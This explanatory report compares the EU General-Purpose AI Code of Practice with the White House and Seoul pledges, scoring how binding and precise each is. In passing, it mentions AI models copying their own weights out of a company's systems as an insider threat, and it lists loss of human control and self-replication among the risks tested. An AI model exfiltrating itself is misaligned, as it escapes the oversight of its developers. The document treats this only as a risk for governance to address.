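# How deep is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice compared with the White House and Seoul pledges?

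## What are the Code of Practice and the voluntary pledges?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689, the Act). The Act binds every provider of such models on the European market, whether or not it signs the Code.

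Two older sets of pledges address many of the same subjects as the Code but are not backed by law. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made the eight White House commitments to the US government. In May 2024, sixteen companies, nine of them also on the White House list, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Many of the same firms signed all three texts, so comparing them is one way to find out what a law and a regulator add to a promise.

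### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had agreed to a list of commitments. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all the commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies commit to red-teaming, in which their own staff and outsiders deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. They are to look in particular at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at control of physical systems, at a model's ability to copy itself, and at bias. They also commit to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and governments.

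Under security, they commit to protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from outside attackers and disloyal insiders, and to encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying bounties. Under trust, they make the other four commitments, which are to provide tools that let people tell whether audio or images came from AI, report publicly on what their new models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and develop AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer. The last commitment seems hard to break, since building useful systems is already an AI company's business.

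Some of the White House commitments apply only to certain models, and the White House changed which ones between July and September 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded every model then on sale, as well as any new model that only matched GPT-4. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model so far. The new wording covers the next big model from a company behind the frontier, which made sense for a second round that included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce.

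Both the administration and the companies treated the commitments as a stopgap. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration described them as a bridge to government action and promised an executive order and work on legislation. It had consulted twenty other governments while developing them. The executive order was later repealed, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the commitments.

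### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The signatories were more international than those of the White House pledges, and included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies, two of them Chinese, signed in February 2025, shortly before the follow-up summit in Paris (MLex, 2025).

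One paragraph of AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists all eight White House commitments in nearly the same words. It presents them as current best practices, which the companies affirm they will implement. The Seoul text adds a promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. A safety framework, or Framework for short, is a company's written policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

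The Seoul text arranges its requirements under three outcomes:

- **Risk management.** Companies assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and they explain how they will keep a model below them. If no safeguard can do that, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.
- **Accountability.** Companies assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the risk management.
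- **Transparency.** Companies tell the public how they are implementing all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.

The promise never to deploy a model above the thresholds is the most demanding commitment in either set of pledges. How much it restricts a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself.

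METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul pledges of May 2024. So a few companies were already doing what they promised in the central Seoul pledge, while the rest took on a new task with a deadline.

The commitments apply to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The text gives no numerical threshold that outsiders could use to identify these models.

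### What the Act covers

The Code can be understood only alongside the Act, which defines its terms. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model or is based in Europe.

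The European Commission's guidelines offer a rule of thumb for "significant generality", which can't be measured directly. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation. Some models that meet these criteria don't qualify, and some that don't meet them do. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original, which excludes most firms that build on other people's models.

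This broad class includes a much smaller one, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of how many people the models reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

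The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, however much computation its training used. A provider whose model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue at that point that the model does not belong in the class, and the Commission decides.

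The definition of high-impact capabilities is close to the Seoul definition of frontier AI. They differ in practice because a model above the computation threshold is presumed to be in the class, and stays there by default even after newer models overtake it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the class. The White House text of July 2023 named GPT-4 as an example of a model its commitments did not yet cover.

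Article 53 sets basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

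*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The article does not specify what counts as an adequate assessment or a sufficient safeguard, and the Code is meant to supply that detail.

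### How experts drafted the Code

The White House and Seoul texts came from governments and companies, whereas thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Drafting began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended, including model providers, companies that use the models, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A first draft followed on 14 November.

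On publication day, the European Commission said that more than 1,000 stakeholders had taken part in developing the Code. In its later questions and answers, it counts over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over three rounds of consultation.

The companies that the Code addresses were among those who commented on it, and how much they shaped it is disputed. *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, records that industry groups mostly found the drafts too restrictive, while safety advocates and civil society thought the drafters had conceded far too much to technology companies.

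After the Code was published, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still had to judge whether it was adequate. Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025) dates the Commission's approval to 1 August 2025, one day before the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI began to apply.

### Three chapters, and the one that matters here

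The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is only for providers of models with systemic risk. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes these providers as a small number of companies.

The transparency chapter centres on a standard form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories use it to record details such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use, and share this information on request with the AI Office or companies building on the model. The copyright chapter deals mostly with web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. Signatories commit not to bypass paywalls, to obey machine-readable signals from site owners who refuse to have their content used,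 and to give rights holders a way to complain.

The longest chapter covers safety and security, and nine of the thirteen experts are named on it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device as the Seoul commitments: each signatory writes a Framework and follows it. The signatory must also assess each model, at least before placing it on the market. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, analyses each one, and decides by criteria fixed in its Framework whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory then explains its conclusions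 to the AI Office in a Model Report.

Most of this has some precedent in the pledges. Red-teaming, protection of model weights, thresholds and Frameworks all appear in the White House text, the Seoul text or both. Copyright appears in neither, so it can't be compared. The transparency chapter overlaps only partly with the pledges, because the White House companies promised reports to the public, while the chapter's form goes to the regulator and business customers. The comparison therefore has to rest mainly on the Safety and Security chapter.

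The White House commitments also cover subjects that the Code's Safety and Security chapter does not. The companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images and to work on society's greatest challenges. The EU handles the marking of AI output through a different article of the Act and a separate code of practice, and the chapter contains no promise to work on problems such as curing diseases. A reader who compared only the range of subjects could conclude that the White House commitments are more ambitious.

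### Dates

The Act's duties took effect before the powers to enforce them. For the first year, the AI Office relied on discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce risks, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and changed its timetable, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps August 2025 as the start date for general-purpose models and August 2027 as the deadline for older ones.

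- **July 2023:** The first seven companies make the White House commitments.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code.
- **2 August 2025:** The Act's duties begin to apply to providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains its enforcement powers, which include fines and, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, demands for access to a model.
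- **2 August 2027:** Providers must have brought models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

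## What does depth mean, and how can it be scored?

Counting the subjects covered would rank the White House commitments above the Code, so the comparison needs a better measure. Research on treaties offers two. Legalization is how law-like an agreement is, and depth is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. The two are easy to confuse because a binding, detailed agreement that a court can enforce looks demanding even if it requires nothing new.

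### The three dimensions of legalization

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split legalization into three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is how far the law binds a party to a commitment. A legally bound party answers for its conduct under the rules and procedures of a legal system, and can't drop the commitment when its preferences change.
- **Precision** is how clearly a text states what conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
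- **Delegation** is how far third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The article lists indicators for each dimension from weak to strong, with separate lists for two kinds of delegation. Numbering the levels in each list from zero turns it into a scale.

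| Score | Obligation | Precision | Dispute resolution | Rule-making and implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | | | | Binding regulations with central enforcement |
| 6 | | | Courts with general jurisdiction, open to private parties | Binding regulations that need members' consent or let them opt out |
| 5 | Unconditional duty, with signs of intent to be legally bound | | Courts with limited jurisdiction, access or authority | Binding internal policies; approval for members to enforce the rules themselves |
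| 4 | Political treaty, with implicit conditions | Determinate rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation | Binding arbitration | Coordination standards |
| 3 | Duty with reservations, conditions or escape clauses | Substantial but limited questions of interpretation | Non-binding arbitration | Draft conventions; monitoring and publicity |
| 2 | Hortatory duty, such as a duty to "endeavor" | Broad areas of discretion | Conciliation or mediation | Recommendations; confidential monitoring |
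| 1 | Recommendations, guidelines, and norms from bodies without power to make law | Standards that mean something only in a specific situation | Institutionalized bargaining | Normative statements |
| 0 | Explicit denial of any intent to be legally bound | No way to tell whether conduct complies | Pure political bargaining | A forum for negotiations |

The article's examples illustrate the obligation ladder. A rule that a diplomatic mission's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place scores 5. The UN climate convention scores 3 where it requires countries to limit emissions only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. The International Monetary Fund's founding articles, under which members are to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, score 2. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies score 1, and a 1992 statement on forests with "Non-Legally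 Binding" in its title scores 0.

A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a precise rule. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, which gets its content only when a court applies it to a particular case. The promise to "provide for high labor standards" in a side agreement to the North American trade treaty leaves governments broad discretion.

### Scoring a text

Each provision is scored separately, because one document can contain very different kinds of commitment. Bodansky (2016) makes this point in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*. The 2015 agreement is a treaty, but only some of its provisions create legal obligations. A provision gets a score on each of the four ladders, or a range where it falls between two rungs, and these together form its profile. To describe a whole text, one can give the middle score and the spread on each ladder.

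Adding up the four scores would give delegation the most weight. The total would run from 0 to 22, and 13 of those points would come from delegation, only because its two scales have more levels. When Abbott and colleagues rank types of agreement, they give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision.

Rescaling the ladders to equal length wouldn't solve the problem, because the rungs give only an order, and there is no reason to treat the steps between them as equal. On the obligation ladder, the step from 1 to 2 goes from texts that don't bind anyone to weak legal duties, while the step from 4 to 5 only removes some implicit conditions from a duty that is already binding.

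Suppose provision X scores 5 on obligation and 1 on precision, while provision Y scores 3 and 4. Y has the higher total, 7 to 6. If the top level of obligation were numbered 8 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but X would have the higher total, 9 to 7, even though neither text had changed.

Profiles can show that one provision is more legalized than another, however anyone numbers the rungs, if it scores at least as high on all four ladders and higher on at least one. If each provision scores higher than the other on at least one ladder, we can't tell from the ladders alone which is more legalized.

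Adding the dimensions' scores together would also hide how they interact. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" but barely defines them. American courts have spent decades working out what counts, and Abbott and colleagues treat this combination of vague rules and strong courts as virtually equal to full legalization. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, note that precision can even indicate low delegation. In 1998, for example, the United States wanted precise definitions of crimes in the charter of the International Criminal Court to leave the court less authority.

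*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) rejects the idea that obligation comes in degrees. It treats an agreement as either legally binding or not, and says that only depth and monitoring arrangements vary by degree. This seems right as a warning about the middle of the ladder, where a score of 2 could be misread as meaning that a duty is partly binding. A scorer should therefore also state whether the provision is legally binding.

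### Three known cases

Abbott and colleagues rate three agreements on their dimensions in words rather than numbers, and these ratings can be used to test the scales. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is strong on every dimension. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and human rights in Europe, is explicitly non-binding, moderately precise and delegates little authority.

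| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Dispute resolution | Rule-making and implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS | 5 | 3–4 | 5 | 5 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 3 | 3–4 | 0 | 0 |
| Helsinki Final Act | 0 | 2–3 | 0 | 0 |

TRIPS scores below the maximum on both delegation scales because only states can bring a case at the World Trade Organization, and because the organization authorizes members to retaliate instead of punishing violators itself.

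The Test Ban Treaty's score of 3 looks low for a binding treaty, but a state can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Counting this clause seems better than ignoring it and giving the ban itself a 5, as a lenient scorer might, because each state judges for itself whether the condition is met. A 3 then has to be read as binding law that states can leave.

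Coarser scoring would lose detail. For example, the article's text calls the Helsinki Final Act moderately precise, but a table in the same article, which allows only "high" and "low", lists its precision as high. As one would expect, TRIPS scores at least as high as the Test Ban Treaty on every scale, and the Test Ban Treaty scores at least as high as the Helsinki Final Act.

### What legal form leaves out

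Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude both the strictness of rules and compliance with them from their measure of legalization. If the measure included compliance, nobody could use it to find out whether legalization improves compliance. Strictness is separate from legalization because a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty.

They illustrate the difference between precision and strictness with a road where drivers normally go 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 is precise but slows nobody down. A sign that reads "drive slowly" is vague, but if drivers take it to mean 10 miles per hour below their normal speed, they slow to 40. A vague rule can therefore be stricter than a precise one, though it usually isn't. People tend to interpret a vague rule in their own favour when no third party has authority to interpret it.

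*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies instruments by their legal status, not their practical effect. It counts a voluntary code only if following the code creates a formal presumption that a company meets a legal duty already in force. The White House commitments would fail that test because they were a stopgap before legislation. This is a reasonable way to map the law, but it can't show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

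### Depth, and why good compliance may mean little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They adopt this as a more practical alternative to their first definition, the extent to which an agreement captures the benefits of perfect cooperation, because that ideal is hard to identify.

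Downs and colleagues were responding to what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars who found that states generally comply with their treaties and that enforcement plays little part in this. These scholars concluded that better management, such as technical help and clearer information, would do more for cooperation than punishment would. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that states promised to do things that were easy for them.

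They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes no more mistakes than its rivals. Counting mistakes can't show whether rehearsals are useless or the orchestra has switched to easier music.

Suppose, for example, that an AI company would spend 20 days testing each new model even if it had signed no code or pledge.

- It promises 20 days and spends 20. Compliance is perfect, and the promise has changed nothing.
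- It promises 22 days and spends 22. Compliance is perfect again, and the promise has added two days.
- It promises 40 days and spends 32. It has broken its promise, which has nevertheless added twelve days.

Counting kept promises would rank the last case worst, although it produced by far the most extra testing. The case also shows why depth has two versions. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) distinguishes the change an agreement requires (20 days here) from the change it brings about (12 days).

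Downs and colleagues add that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because they give each party more to gain by cheating. In their model, two countries would each set tariffs at 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern is that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

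Real treaties give the argument some support. *The Concept of Legalization* rates the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting chemicals high on both obligation and precision, but Downs and colleagues consider it shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. The START treaty is harder to reconcile with the argument, since it cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 percent and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that its apparent depth rests on a comparison with the behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer exists. That may be right, but it also shows how much judgments of depth can depend on the choice of baseline.

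Downs later reported a more systematic test on 50 environmental agreements. Of these, 35 had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten provided for specific sanctions or enforcement, and five were too ambiguous to classify. The correlation between depth and strength of enforcement was 0.74. This result is only suggestive, because the study measured depth as the change in behaviour since signing, which would include changes that were coming anyway. The correlation also doesn't show whether enforcement produced the change or whether states attached enforcement to the treaties that mattered most to them.

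A commitment can also have an effect even when compliance is poor. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, agrees that states can comply without changing anything. Russia's Kyoto Protocol target used 1990 as its baseline, and the collapse of the Soviet economy had already cut Russian emissions far below that level. But Meyer warns against treating broken promises as proof of failure. A government may join a human rights treaty that it can't yet fully honour, and the pressure that follows may improve its conduct over time. The company that promised 40 days in the example above is a similar case.

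Ambitious wording isn't enough to show depth either. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) examines environmental goals that are specific and ambitious but not legally binding, like the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It identifies such goals in 80 treaties across eight policy areas. The goals could have influenced policy in only two of those areas, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer, where they mostly encouraged governments that were already willing to act.

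The Code and the pledges therefore need two separate tests, one of their legal form and one of how much they require companies to change. The second is harder because nobody can observe what a company would have done without signing. Downs and colleagues suggest two substitutes: what the parties were doing when they signed, or a projection of the trend before that. The choice could matter a lot in AI. If the company in the example had been adding ten days of testing every year, a promise of 30 days by next year would be a 50 percent increase over current practice but no increase over the trend.

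Many AI commitments also have no natural unit of measurement. Downs considers depth measurable when an agreement sets a number, such as a 4 percent cut in tariffs, but sometimes impossible to estimate when it requires a change in kind, such as installing a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Writing a safety Framework is more like installing the hotline. One can check whether a company had a Framework before it promised one, but a single figure for depth would be falsely precise.

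### Companies instead of states

Abbott and colleagues wrote mainly about states, but their measure doesn't exclude companies. Their definition of obligation covers "states or other actors", their model of hard law is a domestic statute that caps a pollutant, and one of their examples is European competition law, which binds firms. Applying the measure to companies still changes some things.

States consent to the treaties that bind them, but the Act binds companies without their consent, so any score for obligation has to separate what a company owes because it signed the Code from what it owes under the Act anyway. Lawyers also presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, but they don't presume this about a company's pledge to a government. Some levels of the scale have to be adapted for companies. Instead of national reservations,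 a scorer looks for companies that accept only part of a text, and for phrases like "as appropriate" that let a company decide when a duty applies.

When states delegate authority to a court, they give up some of their own power, but the AI Office got its powers from EU lawmakers, not from the companies it supervises. The delegation score depends on whether anyone other than the company can interpret the commitment, check it and act on a breach. Private access here means that customers, competitors or members of the public can bring a case.

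Precision needs the least adjustment, though vagueness may be less of a problem under the Act than in a treaty. In most areas of international relations, states interpret the vague rules that govern them, much as companies interpret their own voluntary pledges. The EU has agencies and courts that can make a vague rule more specific over time, as American courts did with the Sherman Act.

The argument about easy promises applies most directly to the White House and Seoul pledges, which companies were free to refuse. It applies less to the Act, which companies can avoid only by staying out of the European market. The Code falls in between, since companies commented on the drafts and could decline to sign. The same promise can also be deep for one company and shallow for another, as the Seoul promise to publish a Framework was. Raustiala expects the parties with the shallowest commitments to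 be the most likely to join.

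## How precise is each text?

Precision depends only on wording, so anyone with the three texts can score it. The table below scores each text on six matters, using the precision ladder from 0 to 4. A 4 is a determinate rule, a 2 leaves the company broad discretion, and a 0 is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has complied. A dash means the text has no provision on the matter.

| Matter | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | The Code |
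|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds and the decision to proceed | **—** No threshold and no condition for release | **2** Company sets thresholds for "intolerable" risk and does not deploy a model it can't keep below them | **2–3** Company sets measurable risk tiers and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| Outside evaluation | **2** External red-teaming of major releases, with five areas of focus | **1** External red-teaming; company considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" | **3** Independent evaluators with listed qualifications and access |
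| Protection of model weights | **2** Access only for staff who need it, a programme to detect insider threats, "appropriately secure" storage | **1** Investment in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards | **3** A defined attacker and a list of specific safeguards or equivalents |
| Incident reporting | **0** Company works toward sharing information about risks | **0** Company works toward sharing information | **3–4** First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
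| Reports to government | **1** Close engagement with governments "as appropriate" | **2** More detail for home governments than for the public, "as appropriate" | **4** Framework within five business days of approval; Model Report by the time of release |
| Public reporting | **3** A report on each significant new model in scope, with listed contents | **3** A published Framework by a fixed date, and public updates on how the company carries it out | **2** Summaries "if and insofar as necessary" |

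The median score is 3 for the Code, 2 for the White House commitments and between 1 and 2 for the Seoul commitments. The two pledges would have the same median if the dash counted as a 0. Another scorer could reasonably move most of the individual scores by one point, but the gap on incident reporting would still be wide.

The Seoul text is newer than the White House text but scores lower on outside evaluation and model weights. It affirms the White House commitments almost heading by heading and omits the paragraphs under the headings, which contained most of the detail. For example, the White House companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it. The Seoul text keeps only the heading about investing in safeguards. It focuses instead on thresholds and risk management, which the White House text leaves out.

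### One incident under three texts

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that attackers used its model to break into a hospital's network and steal patient records. Whom must it tell, and by when?

Under the White House commitments, the company has promised to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. It has also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum promise is easy to check, and Wang and colleagues credit all sixteen companies with keeping it because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. But neither promise requires the company to tell anyone about the hospital, and it could stay silent for a year and still claim to be working toward sharing information.

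The Seoul signatories also promise to work toward information sharing, but they don't specify what information they would share. In a separate paragraph, they promise to share details with trusted actors about how they carry out their commitments, but this promise doesn't cover what has gone wrong with a model.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* contains a general promise to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the chapter then turns this into deadlines, which depend on the type of harm:

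| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The duty also applies when the company hasn't established that its model caused the harm but suspects it "with reasonable likelihood".

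The hospital break-in is a cybersecurity breach, so the company must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March. The company must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events, give the dates of the incident, name the model involved and include the available material on the model's role. It must also describe its response and any steps it recommends to the authorities. If it doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report.

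Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, with the first due by 3 April and the second by 1 May. The Code also defines "resolved" to mean that the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If the incident is resolved on 10 May, the final report is due 60 days later, by 9 July. That report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs the attackers used and any safeguards that failed, as well as any related patterns the company has found in its monitoring. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

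If a patient died because the hospital's systems went down, the ten-day deadline for deaths would also apply. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the company would have only two days to report it. Companies get more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, presumably because a breach may still be spreading while the company writes its report.

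These deadlines closely match the textbook description of a legal rule. In *Rules and Standards in International Law*, Bodansky (2003) describes a rule as one where lawmakers decide in advance what legal result follows from a set of facts. Under Measure 9.3, a company that becomes aware that its model played a role in a certain type of harm must report it within a fixed number of days.

The score is 3–4 because the deadlines alone would earn a 4, but the triggers are less definite. Lawyers could argue about when a company "becomes aware" of something that one of its engineers suspected a week earlier, or how serious an injury to someone's mental health must be. The deadlines also have an exception for "exceptional circumstances".

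### What the AI Office receives, and when

The Code is most precise about the documents a company must send to the AI Office. A company must approve its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the Act's computation threshold, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

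A company must submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can submit the report up to 15 business days late only if it supplies an interim report straight away and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

The Code is nearly as specific about what a company must report as about when. The company must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and describe how it ran and scored the tests. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, because a company that picked its own examples could leave out the worrying ones. The AI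 Office can ask for more samples later.

The timetable is loose for updates outside the six-monthly schedule. A company must revise its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, and should do so within "a reasonable amount of time". The five business days for sending the update start only once the company has approved it under its own procedures, so a slow internal review could delay the update without breaking the five-day rule.

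Neither pledge has a comparable timetable. The White House companies promise to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". The Seoul promise to share more detail with home governments is somewhat more specific, but it has no date, and the company decides what is appropriate.

### A defined attacker and independent evaluators

The Code requires each company to write a Security Goal that names the types of attackers it intends to protect against, which must include at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Unless a company specifies the attackers, a promise to keep model weights secure means little, because a safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop an intelligence service.

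The chapter's glossary describes the outside attackers in unusual detail. They are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company's systems.

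An appendix then lists safeguards. A company keeps a register of every device and location where it stores weights, encrypts the weights with at least 256-bit security, and reviews at least every six months which people and software have access. It checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. If it departs from some items on the list, it must achieve the same objectives by other means and justify this in its Model Report.

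The Code's wording is far more specific than the White House's "appropriately secure" storage, but it still leaves a company with important choices. The only outside attacker in the glossary is a non-state one, but the Security Goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", so the company has to judge whether to expect government hackers and how capable they would be. The qualification "as appropriate" applies to several safeguards, including regular outside security reviews, which the Code calls for only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. These choices keep the score at 3.

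The Code also exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are already free to download. Abbott and colleagues point out that drafters can use precision in this way, to define exceptions and loopholes that reduce a rule's effect.

The White House text is detailed on outside evaluation for a three-page document. It requires red-teaming that draws on independent experts for all major public releases of models in scope, and it lists five areas that need significant attention, from weapons to bias. But it doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much access the testers get. When the White House announced the commitments, Fortune (2023) pointed out that they also didn't specify who would audit the technology.

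The Seoul signatories promise external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. They also agree to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks, "if at all". A company could meet this last commitment by saying that no outsiders are involved.

Under the Code, an evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management. Evaluators also need significant expertise in the risk they are testing, experience with model evaluations and suitable information security. The company must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Testers who see only the finished product may miss what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. Evaluators also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business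 days as an example that suits most evaluations.

The Code lets a company skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. As an example of such a search, it gives a public call open for 20 business days.

After release, the company must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. Its protections for evaluators are more definite. The company can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions.

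### How much risk is acceptable?

The White House commitments require companies to test their models for dangers, but set no conditions for releasing them. A company could find that its model gives substantial help with building a biological weapon, publish a summary of that finding and release the model without breaking the red-teaming commitment.

The Seoul commitments and the Code both make release depend on a judgment about risk. Seoul signatories should explain how they chose their thresholds for "intolerable" risk, give specific examples of intolerable situations and seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. The thresholds should also be clear enough to assess whether a model has crossed them.

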